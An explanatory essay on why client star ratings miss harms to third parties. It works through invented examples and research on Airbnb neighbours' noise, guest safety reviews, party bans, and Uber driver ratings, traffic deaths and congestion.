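# Why client ratings miss harms to third parties

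## What a client rating measures, and what counts as harm to a third party

A client rating is a score or review that a client gives a service after receiving it. The client is the person or firm that buys or commissions the service. The provider is the person, firm or AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf) that does the work and is rated. Online marketplaces such as eBay, Airbnb and Uber ask clients for these ratings, usually as one to five stars with an optional comment. A provider's past ratings form its reputation, which new clients use to choose among providers they don't know. A third party, or outsider, is anyone else the job affects, such as a neighbour, another driver, a rival firm or the public.

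Suppose a household pays a man with a van to clear out a garage that contains some half-full tins of paint. The depot would charge 4 dollars to take the paint. The man pours it down a storm drain instead and takes the 4 dollars off the bill. The drain runs into a stream, and 1,000 people who live along it each end up worse off by one cent. The client gains 4 dollars, the provider breaks even because he passed on the whole saving, and the outsiders together lose 10 dollars. Total welfare, which here is just the sum of everyone's gains and losses, falls by 6 dollars.

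The client got a clean garage for less than expected and gives five stars. None of the 1,000 outsiders does anything, because finding out who poured the paint, or even writing an email about it, would take time worth far more than the cent each of them lost. If the worker does 500 such jobs in a year, clients gain 2,000 dollars and outsiders lose 5,000, but each outsider loses only 5 dollars, spread across all 500 jobs.

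### How a score disciplines a provider

Ratings change how providers behave because a client's score affects how many later clients choose the provider and what they will pay. A provider who anticipates this takes it into account when deciding how much effort to put in. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the empirical research, models this as a game between a buyer and a seller who may be honest or opportunistic. In a single round, the opportunistic seller takes the money and ships nothing. When there is a second round, a seller who cheats in the first gets no further order, so even an opportunistic seller ships in the first round if the future matters enough. The second buyer can be a different person, as long as the record of the first sale reaches them.

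Suppose careful work costs a repairer 10 dollars more than sloppy work, and a bad rating would lose him two later jobs worth 20 dollars of profit each. He takes care because saving 10 dollars now would cost him 40 later. That loss is his only deterrent, so if the client would give the same rating either way, he does sloppy work and saves the 10 dollars.

The evidence for the later steps is decent. *The “Sharing” Economy* (2016), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission, summarises research in which higher-rated sellers were more likely to make a sale and earned a premium over lower-rated sellers of the same good. The best-known test of the effect on effort came in 2008, when eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers. Negative reviews of sellers fell by half, even though buyers could now criticise without fear of a bad mark in return, according to a study by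 Hui and colleagues that Sterner describes. The researchers concluded that sellers were trying harder and that weak ones were leaving. Another study of the same change found no significant rise in departures, so the conclusion about effort is safer.

### Errors in the score itself

Ratings are unreliable even as measures of client satisfaction, and they mostly err upward. Estimates of the share of fake reviews run from 5% to 33%, depending on the platform and detection method. More than 99% of eBay feedback was positive, but one analysis that allowed for silent and intimidated buyers, also in Sterner's survey, estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. Retaliation by sellers has largely disappeared because platforms now either let only buyers criticise or reveal both sides' reviews at once. But people still herd, drifting towards the scores they can already see. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation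 Failure*, points out that reviewers spend the time while strangers get the benefit, so reviews come too slowly and disproportionately from delighted or furious clients.

These are all errors in measuring a target, and the target matters more here than the errors. Sterner treats each review as the provider's true reputation plus an error. True reputation is the verdict an objective reviewer would give on the provider's performance in the transaction. If the errors average zero, vary little and are independent, the mean of many reviews settles on that true value. Platforms have worked for years to get closer to it.

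The error in the garage job's rating may already be zero, since an objective reviewer standing in the garage would also give five stars. The paint in the stream was never part of what the rating measures, so it doesn't bias the rating. Sterner's definition allows for "other relevant factors", so a platform could in principle ask about conduct towards outsiders, but someone would have to know about the paint to report it.

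### Externalities, and losses that are only lost sales

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on a third party and is not included in the price. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the traditional example of pollution. The polluter counts the direct costs of production but not the costs to people nearby, so the private cost is lower than the cost to society and the polluter produces too much. For the man with the van, the drain costs nothing and the depot costs 4 dollars, but the drain costs everyone together 10 dollars. Externalities can also be positive. *Self-Regulation and Innovation in the Peer-to-Peer Sharing Economy* (Cohen and Sundararajan, 2015) mentions local restaurants that gain when short-term rentals bring visitors to a neighbourhood. A guest's rating of the room does not record that gain either.

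Economists have two classic remedies for harms like the paint. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax the polluter by the amount of the harm. A 10-dollar tax on pouring paint down the drain would send the van to the depot, but nobody is there to levy it. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes strike a bargain instead. The outsiders would pay up to 10 dollars to keep the paint out of the stream, and the client would accept anything above 4, so everybody would gain at a price of 5 dollars, or half a cent per outsider. But collecting half a cent from each of 1,000 people would cost more than it raised, and they would still need some way to check that the paint went to the depot. Helbling notes that bargaining requires clear property rights, low costs of dealing and no hidden information, and none of these conditions holds for the stream. *Air pollution*,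 a CORE Econ textbook chapter, likewise traces external effects to property rights and contracts that do not cover the harm.

Ratings came into these markets because buyers know less than sellers about what is on offer. Cohen and Sundararajan treat harm to third parties as a separate problem. They favour letting platforms do much of the regulating, and they credit feedback systems with narrowing the gap in knowledge between guest and host. But for externalities, such as a noisy guest or one more taxi in heavy traffic, they conclude that some intervention by an outside party seems necessary. The FTC's staff made a similar distinction in a passage quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service. Platforms earn money from transactions, so they have a direct reason to protect the people who transact, but they "may have weaker incentives" to deal with effects on anyone else.

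Competitors are a difficult case because they are third parties too, and competition hurts them. Suppose a cleaner charges 50 dollars for a job that costs her 40. A newcomer with better equipment can do the same job for 30, and charges 45. The client saves 5 dollars, the newcomer makes 15, and the first cleaner loses the 10 she would have made. The net gain is 10 dollars, which equals the fall in the real cost of the job. Her loss is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. In an ordinary competitive market, such a loss is not a sign of market failure. There may be good reasons to help her, but lowering the newcomer's rating for taking her customer would punish him for being better at the job.

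Now suppose the newcomer's costs are 48 dollars, and he wins the job at 50 by posting fake one-star reviews of her. The client pays what he would have paid anyway and gets the same clean floor. She loses 10 dollars, the newcomer gains 2, and the other 8 are wasted. (Sterner finds that fake attacks on competitors are less common than fake praise for oneself, partly because sellers see them as riskier.) Collusion can do similar damage. If the established firms persuade the only local supplier to refuse an efficient newcomer, the job goes on costing 40 dollars when it could have cost 30. These cases differ from fair competition, in which the client turns to a better offer, because somebody kept the client from finding or getting one. The saboteur's client, who doesn't know about the fake reviews, will probably rate him well.

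### When harm raises the score, and when it lowers it

A line of arithmetic helps to sort out how a client's rating can respond to harm. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

harm weight = b − s × k

The harm weight is how much the client's rating rises or falls when the provider does one more unit of harm to outsiders. Let b be the client's own gain from the harm, s the chance that the client notices it, and k the number of points a client who notices takes off the rating. Suppose one rating point stands for one dollar of value to the client, and one unit of harm is the paint in the stream. Then b is 4. Suppose also that the client is unusually conscientious and, on noticing the harm, would take off a point for each of the 10 dollars the outsiders lost. Then k is 10.

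| Chance of noticing (s) | Harm weight | What dumping does to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | Raises it |
| 0.4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | Leaves it unchanged |
| 0.8 | 4 − 8 = −4 | Lowers it, by less than the net damage of 6 |

A score that tracked total welfare would fall by 6 points, but this client's harm weight falls only to zero, and only if she notices the dumping every time. For a less scrupulous client, whose k is 3, the harm weight stays at +1 even if she watches the paint go down the drain. The harm weight is also zero if the provider keeps the 4 dollars and the client sees nothing, because b and s are then both zero. He still profits from dumping, and the rating gives him no reason to stop.

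One reason to expect a positive b is that clients may rate value for money. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper in the journal *Management Science*, assumes that they do. In its model, a client leaves a positive rating when their surplus (the value of the service minus its price) exceeds the bother of rating, which varies evenly across clients from zero to some maximum. The chance of a positive rating is then the surplus divided by that maximum. If the maximum is 40 dollars and the garage job is worth 10 dollars more than its price, the chance is 25%. A 4-dollar discount raises it to 35%. The paper is about new sellers who discount to collect good ratings, but the arithmetic is the same for a provider who funds the discount by shifting his costs onto third parties. Later clients see the score but not what earlier clients paid, so they can't tell whether it reflects good work or a low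 price.

Data also support this. In a study of restaurants on the review site Yelp that Sterner cites, a 1% rise in prices lowered ratings by 2.5% to 5%. On a four-star average, that is a drop of 0.1 to 0.2 stars, which is large for such a small price increase.

For s, the most useful evidence comes from a setting where the client is the victim. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) compared Yelp reviews of New York City restaurants with the violations that health inspectors found in them. Reviews were informative about faults that diners experience directly, such as pests and food at the wrong temperature. For example, the word "roach" predicted cockroach violations, and "nauseous" predicted unsafe food temperatures. Reviews were much less informative about workers' hygiene and the upkeep of the premises. Among restaurants that sometimes sold out on a booking site, a review with signs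 of poor hygiene made selling out less likely in the following weeks. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp also committed fewer violations, but specifically of the kinds that reviews could reveal, so their effort went into what clients could notice. Diners have good reason to care about a dirty kitchen because they eat the food, yet their reviews revealed little about much of what inspectors check. Clients are probably no better, as a rule, at spotting harm to other people, though they can see some of it directly, such as a driver speeding.

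The size of k is harder to estimate. Arbel's account of why people write reviews gives some reason to expect it to be small, since people usually take the trouble to write because they feel strongly about their own experience. A client who is mildly uneasy about a stranger's stream, but whose job came in under budget, seems to have a weak motive by comparison.

The formula does not include the outsiders' loss. Suppose the paint were ten times as toxic and cost each of the 1,000 people ten cents. The client's gain would still be 4 dollars, the chance of noticing would still be 0.1, and k would change only if the client learned how toxic the paint was. If she didn't, dumping would still add 3 points to the score, even though the net damage would rise from 6 dollars to 96. The people along the stream could report their loss, but marketplaces generally take ratings only from the parties to a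 sale. Ratings from another thousand honest clients would only make the estimate of that 3-point increase more precise.

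## Home-sharing: guests rate the stay and neighbours bear the noise

Home-sharing sites such as Airbnb let people rent out their own homes for short stays. The guest is the client, the host is the provider, and the nearest third parties in a block of flats are the neighbours. They put up with noise, a worn-out hallway and strangers coming and going, while the host collects the money. Filippas and Horton (2018) built an economic model of this problem in *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors*. Critics also blame home-sharing for higher rents, but Filippas and Horton set that aside as a pecuniary externality. They don't measure the direct costs to neighbours and knew of no attempt to do so. They take the costs as given and ask who should decide whether a tenant may host.

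### Who decides, and what they count

In the model, a tenant who hosts earns the going price p over a year and bears a personal cost c, which covers the time it takes and any dislike of having strangers at home. Each of the n other tenants in the building loses an amount e. The tenant hosts if

p ≥ c

but hosting makes people better off overall only if

p ≥ c + n × e

The guest's benefit doesn't need a separate term, because the last guest to book values the stay at about what they pay for it.

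An invented example shows how much the gains from home-sharing depend on who decides. A city has 100 buildings with 10 flats each, and the guests in one flat cost each of its nine neighbours 200 dollars a year, or 1,800 dollars in all. Hosting costs the most willing tenant 10 dollars a year, the next 20, and so on. The going price starts at 7,800 dollars a year and falls by 10 dollars with every host who joins. The gains below are compared with a city without home-sharing and are rounded to thousands of dollars a year.

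| Who decides | Hosts | Price (dollars) | Residents' gain | Guests' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenant | 390 | 3,900 | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Building owners | 300 | 4,800 | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| A city serving its residents | 200 | 5,800 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

When tenants decide for themselves, they keep becoming hosts until the price falls to the next tenant's cost. The 390th host earns 3,900 dollars and has costs of 3,900, so gains nothing, while the neighbours lose 1,800. Residents as a group still gain slightly, but only because some have low hosting costs. If every tenant had the same cost, competition would push the price down to that cost, leaving no profit to offset the noise. Tenants who don't host are worse off in both cases.

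A city government that counts only its residents' interests allows too few hosts. Guests don't vote in the city, so it limits the number of hosts to keep prices high, as a monopolist would. Residents do best with 200 hosts, but guests would have paid enough for the next hundred to cover those hosts' costs and compensate neighbours for the noise. With these numbers, the city's limit is slightly worse overall than unrestricted hosting, though it would be better if guests were louder.

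Building owners in the model make the right decision about whether to allow hosting, even though they care only about rent. Allowing guests costs them almost nothing. If buildings that allow hosting could charge higher rents, other owners would switch to allowing it until the premium disappeared, and the same goes for a premium on quiet. Both kinds of building therefore charge the same rent, and owners are indifferent between them. Tenants then choose a building by comparing the profit from hosting with the nuisance of living among hosts. Those who want to host live in 30 of the 100 buildings, where everybody hosts, and the rest live in the other 70, which have no guests.

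The 300th host is only just willing to move in. He earns 4,800 dollars, but bears 3,000 dollars in costs of his own and 1,800 dollars' worth of noise from the nine other hosts, which leaves him exactly as well off as a tenant in a quiet building. He ignores the noise his own guests make, but because he suffers as much from the other nine hosts as they suffer from him, his decision still gives noise the right weight. This happens without anyone measuring the noise, whereas a city that wanted to tax it would need to know n × e for every building.

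### When the noise leaves the building

All of this assumes that the nuisance stays inside the building. Filippas and Horton defend this assumption by arguing that noise and smells fade quickly with distance, and that worn hallways and lost security are inherently problems within a building. They also consider what happens if the assumption fails, using a row of buildings in which a quarter of the nuisance reaches every flat in the buildings on either side. In the invented city, each host would then cost another 20 people 50 dollars each, which adds 1,000 dollars to the 1,800. The right number of hosts falls, and rents now depend on what the building next door allows. The owners' decisions can still be efficient if the keenest hosts are also the people who mind noise least, because buildings that allow hosting will then cluster together.

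The assumption looks weakest for detached houses. Filippas and Horton expect home-sharing to do less harm there because no neighbours live under the same roof. But any harm from a loud party falls on people outside the property, and the owner may well be the host, in which case letting the building owner decide means letting the host decide.

The sorting also works only if people move house. In the researchers' computer simulations, tenants usually sorted themselves within a few rounds, but moving costs kept some people in the wrong kind of building, which reduced the gains.

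### The test on New York rents

If owners are indifferent, a building's policy on guests should make no difference to its rent. There was no good data on such policies at the time, so Filippas and Horton looked instead at whether a building allows subletting and whether it allows dogs. Like home-sharing, each costs the owner little, matters to some tenants and can annoy the others. The two collected 21,262 New York listings from the rental site StreetEasy in February 2017. They trained one statistical model to predict each flat's rent from its size, location and dozens of other features, and another to predict its policy. Then they checked whether the unexplained part of the rent was correlated with the unexplained part of the policy.

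Flats in buildings that advertised subletting rented for about 10% more on average, and flats that allowed dogs for about a third more. Both differences disappeared after the adjustment. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to in-flat washers and dryers, which do cost the owner money, and found a premium of about 14%.

The estimate for dogs is precise, but the one for subletting is much less precise than Filippas and Horton suggest when they call it a precisely estimated zero. Only about 1.1% of the listings mentioned subletting, and the margin of error on the final estimate runs from roughly 8% lower rent to 9% higher.

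Even finding no difference in rent would be only indirect evidence. New York landlords can't unreasonably refuse a sublet, so an advertisement that allows subletting mostly signals that the landlord won't be difficult. Rents would also be equal if tenants hardly cared about the policy, in which case there would be little sorting. The data don't cover noise or the number of hosts, so the test supports one step of the argument but doesn't show that the right number of people host.

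### What guests write about

The model's equations do not include reviews, although Filippas and Horton mention reputation systems as one way that platforms enforce better behaviour and remove bad actors. These systems would help neighbours only if scores fell when neighbours suffered.

A guest rents a large flat for a Saturday night while the host is away and invites 30 friends. The music is loud, but nobody complains until two in the morning. In the earlier formula, the guest's gain from the harm (b) is the party itself. His chance of noticing the noise (s) is close to 1 because he is standing in it, but the number of points he takes off for it (k) is probably close to zero because he chose to make it. The harm weight is therefore likely to be positive, and a flat may earn five stars because it suits parties. This is inferred from the guest's motives, not measured. If a neighbour bangs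 on the door, the guest might take off a star because he is annoyed at the neighbour, not because of the noise.

Airbnb also lets hosts review guests, and a host who comes home to broken glass will presumably mention it. These reviews protect neighbours only where their interests overlap with the host's. A guest who is loud but tidies up can avoid a bad review. Neighbours can't post reviews because Airbnb's current policy, *Authentic and trustworthy reviews*, allows them only from people who took part in the booking or from someone writing on their behalf.

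Guests sometimes write about the neighbourhood. In *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, Culotta, Jin and colleagues (2023) searched 4.8 million guest reviews from Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, New Orleans and New York, covering May 2015 to December 2019. They looked for words such as "unsafe", and counted a review as about the surroundings if such a word appeared within 20 words of a word like "neighborhood" or "outside". About 0.5% of reviews raised a safety concern, and just under half of those were about the area rather than the property.

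Although these comments were rare, they came to track official crime figures fairly well in low-income and minority areas. When postcodes there were ranked by accumulated safety comments and by official crime figures, the correlation between the two rankings was as high as 0.75. After a listing received its first comment about an unsafe area, its occupancy fell by about 1.8% and its price by about 1.5%. Listings within 0.3 miles were also hurt. Guests who had written the comments were 60% less likely to book on Airbnb again than similar guests who had not, though people who write such comments may be more easily put off anyway. RPI's *Five Million Airbnb Reviews Illuminate Guests’ Crime and Safety Concerns* (2025), a university summary of the published study, reports that worries about hazards inside the property reduced repeat bookings by less.

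A platform could therefore be tempted to hide such comments. Culotta and colleagues simulated Airbnb removing them all and found that its booking revenue would rise by 0.04%, while guests would lose 0.029% of the benefit they get from their stays. If Airbnb instead made every guest as alert to the danger as the people who had written the comments, guests would gain 0.175%. The value of bookings could rise by up to 0.3% or fall by up to 1.3%, depending on how prices responded and whether the alert covered nearby listings. These effects are small. In a revised abstract, the researchers add that a platform has less reason to hide the comments if guests form a realistic idea of the average risk anyway, or learn from their own stays for long enough.

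Airbnb tightened its review rules in December 2019. In *Making reviews more relevant and useful for our community*, it told hosts that it might remove reviews that contained only irrelevant content, such as complaints about public transport or "the type of people in your neighborhood". Some guests said on social media that Airbnb had deleted their warnings, but Culotta and colleagues found no sign of systematic removal. The current policy is more permissive. It lets guests mention things outside the host's control, such as a noisy neighbourhood, because future guests might want to know about them.

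But all these comments are about danger or annoyance to the guest. None of this research looks at guests who frighten the neighbours or keep them awake. If a party in one flat disturbs a guest in the next, that guest's complaint may even lower the score of the quiet flat they stayed in.

### The side effect that platforms do measure

Marketplaces closely study one kind of harm to third parties. A bad seller can put a buyer off the whole site, so every other seller there loses a customer. Those sellers had no part in the bad sale, and the ratings often fail to warn of it.

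*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) examined this on eBay. Because nearly all feedback was positive and unhappy buyers often stayed silent, Nosko and Tadelis divided a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those with no feedback. Two sellers with 99 positive ratings and one negative each look identical to buyers, but if one made 120 sales and the other 150, they score 82.5% and 66% on this measure. Buyers couldn't see or calculate these scores because eBay didn't publish the number of sales.

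They then tracked all purchases up to May 2014 by 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011. Buying from a seller in the top quarter of the hidden measure rather than the bottom quarter raised the chance of another eBay purchase within 180 days by about 4 percentage points. The effect on returning to the same seller was only about half as large, so much of the benefit of good service went to other sellers. New buyers reacted far more strongly than experienced ones, as one would expect of people still making up their minds about the site.

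An experiment supported this. For about three weeks from mid-December 2011, eBay moved sellers with better hidden scores up the search results for 10% of its US traffic. Among users the researchers could assign cleanly to one group, 61.9% of those who saw the new ranking bought again within 180 days, against 61.6% of the rest. The gap shrank to 0.1 points after adjustment for users' past behaviour but remained statistically significant. The new ranking raised the average hidden score behind a purchase only slightly, from 61.6% to 62.3%. Users who saw it were just as likely to buy something during the experiment, so the later gain came with no visible loss of sales.

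Coles, Jaffe and colleagues, several of whom worked at Airbnb, extended the idea in *Quality Externalities on Platforms* using the company's own data. For each listing, they counted how many more trips its guests went on to take, subtracted the number predicted from the guests' characteristics and trip details, and averaged the difference. They called this average guest return propensity. Among 428,000 listings with at least 20 past trips, its correlation with the star rating was only 0.04. The researchers don't know why it is so low. Their best guess is that guests rate what seems particular to one home, but decide whether to return based on what they think is true of Airbnb homes in general.

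Guests who travel a lot might choose different homes, so Coles and colleagues needed close to random variation in the homes people saw. Two people who search Airbnb for the same place and dates often see different homes, because availability changes and the company keeps running experiments on its search results. The researchers used those differences to estimate a home's own effect on later trips. A home one standard deviation higher on return propensity led its guest to take 0.60 more trips later, an increase of 29% and more than twice the effect of a similar increase in star rating.

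Airbnb has an obvious reason to act on this, because it takes a fee on all the later business that a good stay creates. In the model that Coles and colleagues use, a host gains from better quality only in proportion to the host's share of the market, so a host with a thousandth of the bookings gets a thousandth of that business. Airbnb can tell better homes from weak ones using its booking records. It can then move the better homes up the search results, and help the weak ones improve, charge them more or remove them.

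None of those records would show what happened to a neighbour. Return propensity depends on the guest's later bookings, so a guest who enjoys a party at the flat and books again the next month raises its score. The measure accounts for a loss to the platform that the star rating misses, but like the star rating, it leaves out the people next door.

In Filippas and Horton's model, a platform gains from quieter guests when building owners decide whether to allow hosting, but not when tenants decide. The platform earns a percentage of each booking. Building owners take noise into account, so halving it in the invented city raises the number of hosts from 300 to 345 and total bookings from 1.44 to 1.50 million dollars. Tenants ignore the noise, so halving it leaves the number of hosts at 390 and the platform's income unchanged. Filippas and Horton nevertheless argue that platforms have strong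 incentives to reduce noise, because quieter guests would mean more hosting whoever decides.

Landlords and lawmakers can put some pressure on Airbnb. New York legislators cited the harm to neighbours when they raised fines on illegal hosts, and AIMCO, a building management company, gave it as a main reason for suing Airbnb. Airbnb set up a "friendly buildings" programme that gives owners tools to track and limit their tenants' hosting, which is close to the approach the model supports. But pressure from landlords and lawmakers reaches the company through courts and city governments, and it takes effect more slowly than a lost booking.

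### Complaints, party bans and what future guests see

Neighbours can report parties, noise and other concerns through Airbnb's *Neighborhood Support* page, where the company promises to investigate and reply by email. They don't need an Airbnb account. Airbnb added a telephone hotline to its existing online form around December 2019, and admitted in *Building trust in our local communities* that it had not been good enough at keeping people informed after they complained. Like the number on the back of a lorry, the service depends on an outsider knowing whom to call, and a neighbour may not know that the flat upstairs is on Airbnb.

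Airbnb has also tightened its rules on parties, which it once left to hosts. According to Michigan Public (2022), the company banned parties open to all comers and "chronic party houses" in 2019, banned all parties temporarily in August 2020 and made the ban permanent in 2022. In 2021 it suspended about 6,600 people for breaking the temporary ban. Airbnb now screens bookings in advance, using the guest's time on the site, past positive reviews, distance from the listing and length of trip, according to its *Building trust*. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, this kind of screening turned more than 20,000 people in the United States away from booking entire homes, according to Airbnb's *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend* (2026).

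Airbnb's figures suggest that parties have become less common. The company said in 2022 that party reports had fallen 44% year to year since the temporary ban. *airbnb cracking down on memorial day house parties*, a report by the television station WKBW, gives a fall of 64% in California. In 2025, fewer than about 0.06% of US stays led to a party report. At that rate, a flat with 100 stays a year would have roughly one report every 17 years.

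These numbers come from the company and count reports, so they miss parties that nobody reported. They also seem to miss nuisances like a suitcase dragged across a wooden floor at five every morning, which is closer to the everyday nuisance in Filippas and Horton's model. The ban began during the pandemic, when closed bars had been pushing parties into rented homes, so some of the decline might have happened without it.

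Airbnb can remove a guest's account after a complaint, and it can remove a house where parties keep happening. Otherwise, a complaint has no visible effect on the listing. Culotta and colleagues note that future guests can't see reports to the hotline, and Airbnb doesn't say on its page for neighbours that a complaint will change any rating. A flat with four complaints from the family downstairs can therefore keep its 4.9 stars, and a guest who doesn't want to disturb anyone has no way of knowing to avoid it.

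## Ride-hailing: riders rate the trip and the street bears crashes, congestion and exhaust

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft match a passenger with a nearby driver, who usually drives their own car. The rider is the client, the driver is the provider, and the third parties are pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles and anyone who breathes the exhaust. Rider ratings have one advantage over guest reviews in home-sharing, because a driver who brakes late or texts at the wheel endangers the rider as well as people on the street.

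### How the stars work

Uber riders can rate their driver from one to five stars after each trip. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) examined 7.8 million trips in Chicago in early 2017 on UberX, the company's main service. Riders rated 29.8% of them. With an older version of the app, which showed a rating screen after every trip, they rated about 60%. Most ratings were five stars, and riders were slightly more likely to leave a rating when the trip was slow or jerky.

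Riders also know a low score can hurt the driver. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a Lyft driver in California who posted a notice in his car explaining the rating scale. According to the notice, four stars meant the driver was terrible and the company should fire him slowly.

He was exaggerating, but not wildly. Riders see the average of a driver's last 500 ratings. In 2017, Uber sent a warning when both that average and the average of the last 50 fell below 4.6, and a second warning when both fell below 4.5. It suspended drivers below 4.4, who could return after passing a course on quality. Drivers who stayed below 4.4 after that got a final warning and then permanently lost access. Each step also required at least 25 more rated trips. Drivers with scores under 4.6 made 7.4% of all trips, and those under 4.4 made 1.3%, so few drivers were close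 to removal.

### What riders mark down

Drivers' phones recorded their position, speed and acceleration every two seconds while the app was open, so Athey and colleagues could compare riders' star ratings with how the car was driven. They counted braking or acceleration as hard if the speed changed by more than about 4.5 miles per hour in a second. They compared speed block by block with other UberX trips on the same stretch of road, and used software to detect whether the driver was holding the phone. To separate the effect of driving from that of a driver's charm or a clean car, they compared trips by the same driver and allowed for differences in route and time of the week.

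The table gives the average change in a trip's rating when each measure rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between trips.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in rating (stars) |
|---|---|
| Trip time, relative to Uber's estimate | −0.023 |
| Distance, relative to Uber's estimate | −0.011 |
| Speed on the fastest stretches | −0.006 |
| Phone handling | −0.006 |
| Hard acceleration | −0.004 |
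| Hard braking | −0.004 |
| Speed on the slowest stretches | +0.004 |

Riders do mark down dangerous driving, so the harm weight for these habits has the right sign, but it is tiny. A driver one standard deviation worse on each of top speed, phone handling, acceleration and braking would lose about 0.02 stars, less than the penalty for a slow trip. A driver rated 4.8 would need to lose ten times as much to get the first warning.

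The small numbers are limited evidence, partly because ratings are noisy. Differences between riders explain about 30% of the variation in ratings, while differences between drivers explain less than 5%. The figures also describe ordinary variation. A rider who feared for her life may well have given one star, but an average over two million rated trips would hardly show it.

The rating penalty for fast driving also depends on the rider's schedule. In the morning rush, a higher top speed had no detectable effect on the rating, while riders cared more than usual about speed on the slow stretches. Drivers seem to have noticed, since UberX drivers were 0.27 standard deviations slower on their fastest stretches than taxi drivers on similar trips outside rush hour, but only 0.16 slower in the morning rush, when the difference in hard braking also nearly disappeared. Some riders also got consistently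 faster trips than others, particularly in the morning. Athey and colleagues conclude that riders influence how their drivers drive, though commuters who repeat the same route could account for part of the pattern.

A pedestrian would want to know whether the car gave way at a crossing, but the phone data don't show this. Speed is compared with other trips, not with the speed limit, so if every Uber driver on a street does 40 in a 30 zone, a driver who does 40 counts as typical. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road counts the same as braking hard after looking at a text message. Athey and colleagues combined the measures into one driving score, weighting each by its effect on star ratings, so the score describes the driving that riders like.

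Warnings changed drivers' behaviour. After the first one, drivers handled their phones less and their ratings rose by about 0.11 stars. But the driving score, also in stars, rose by only 0.0006, so measured driving accounts for about half a percent of the improvement in ratings. The rest could have come from friendlier conversation, a cleaner car or ratings recovering on their own after a bad run.

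All these numbers are from the 2019 draft. *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, the version published in *Management Science*, keeps the finding that drivers improve after warnings. The draft rated UberX driving slightly better than driving by taxi drivers, who need a licence but face no penalty from Uber for low stars. The published version describes the two as comparable. *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025), a Stanford account of the final study, reports that warned drivers also took more efficient routes and stopped closer to the place the rider had requested.

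A platform with this data can act without waiting for a rider to complain. Uber's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes checking complaints about harsh driving against the phone's record, and protecting the driver's rating if the complaint proves wrong. The company also suggested contacting drivers who cover a route much faster than average, which could catch speeding that the rider enjoyed. Feedback from sensors also seems to improve driving. In a randomised experiment, Uber gave some drivers a dashboard of their own trips, and they drove better, with the improvement mostly among those who had been in the worst tenth.

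### Deaths, delay and fuel

Even if every driver were careful, more cars on the road would mean more crashes. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2023) studied how traffic deaths changed as ride-hailing reached US cities at different times. If deaths rise in each city around its own start date, a national trend is a less likely explanation. They found that the arrival of ride-hailing was associated with an increase of about 3% in traffic deaths and fatal accidents. The increase affected pedestrians as well as people in vehicles.

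Their other results suggest why. After ride-hailing arrived, people drove more miles on main roads, spent more hours in traffic and registered more new cars. The effects were larger in cities where more people had used public transport or carpooled, as we would expect if many riders had switched from buses or carpools. They roughly estimated the annual cost of the lives lost at 5.33 to 13.24 billion dollars.

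The estimate doesn't prove that ride-hailing caused the deaths. Companies chose when to enter each city, and something else that makes roads dangerous might have arrived at about the same time. Smartphones are the obvious candidate, but the effect remained after Barrios and colleagues allowed for their spread.

Many people had expected ride-hailing to save lives by reducing drunk driving, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. The idea is plausible, because someone who has been drinking can take an Uber home instead of driving. Some researchers have found that alcohol-related deaths fell after Uber arrived, while others have found no change. A drop in drunk driving would be compatible with the 3% estimate, which covers all deaths and so already subtracts any lives saved this way. But if total deaths fell, the estimate is wrong. Star ratings would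 not help in either case, because a pedestrian who gets home safely when a drunk person takes an Uber instead of driving doesn't rate the ride.

The evidence on congestion is more detailed, at least for San Francisco. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) compares the city's traffic in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, with its traffic in 2016. For six weeks in autumn 2016, researchers collected the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars every five seconds. Cars disappeared from the data when they accepted a passenger and reappeared after dropping the passenger off. The researchers used this to estimate how many ride-hailing cars used each street and where they stopped.

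The city also gained about 70,000 residents and 158,000 jobs in those six years. Erhardt and colleagues predicted how such changes would affect traffic using the city's travel model, which accounts for population, jobs and changes to the roads but not for ride-hailing. They compared the predictions with recorded speeds on about 1,450 stretches of road at different times of day. Traffic had slowed by more than the model predicted, especially where and when ride-hailing was common.

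They estimated that delay, the extra time vehicles spend on a trip compared with an empty road, rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016 and would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing. Each ride-hailing car added the equivalent of 0.69 cars to the traffic, because some riders would otherwise have driven or taken another car. Each pickup or drop-off also disrupted the nearest lane for 145 seconds on a major street and 79 seconds on a smaller main street. A passenger takes only about a minute to get in or out, but the queue behind the stopped car needs time to clear.

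Uber's representatives blamed deliveries and tourism instead. Erhardt and colleagues calculate that extra tourists added at most about 1% to trips within the city. They lacked the data to rule out deliveries, but deliveries would explain the pattern only if delivery vans had increased on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing cars.

Other studies disagree that ride-hailing worsens congestion. Li and colleagues found that congestion fell in US urban areas after Uber entered, and New York's city government concluded that ride-hailing had not caused the recent rise in congestion there. Erhardt and colleagues object that Li's team knew only when Uber arrived in a metropolitan area, not how many rides people took or on which streets. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the 3% estimate for deaths, insofar as that estimate relies on entry dates. The San Francisco study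 measures ride-hailing far better, though a dense city with good public transport may not be typical.

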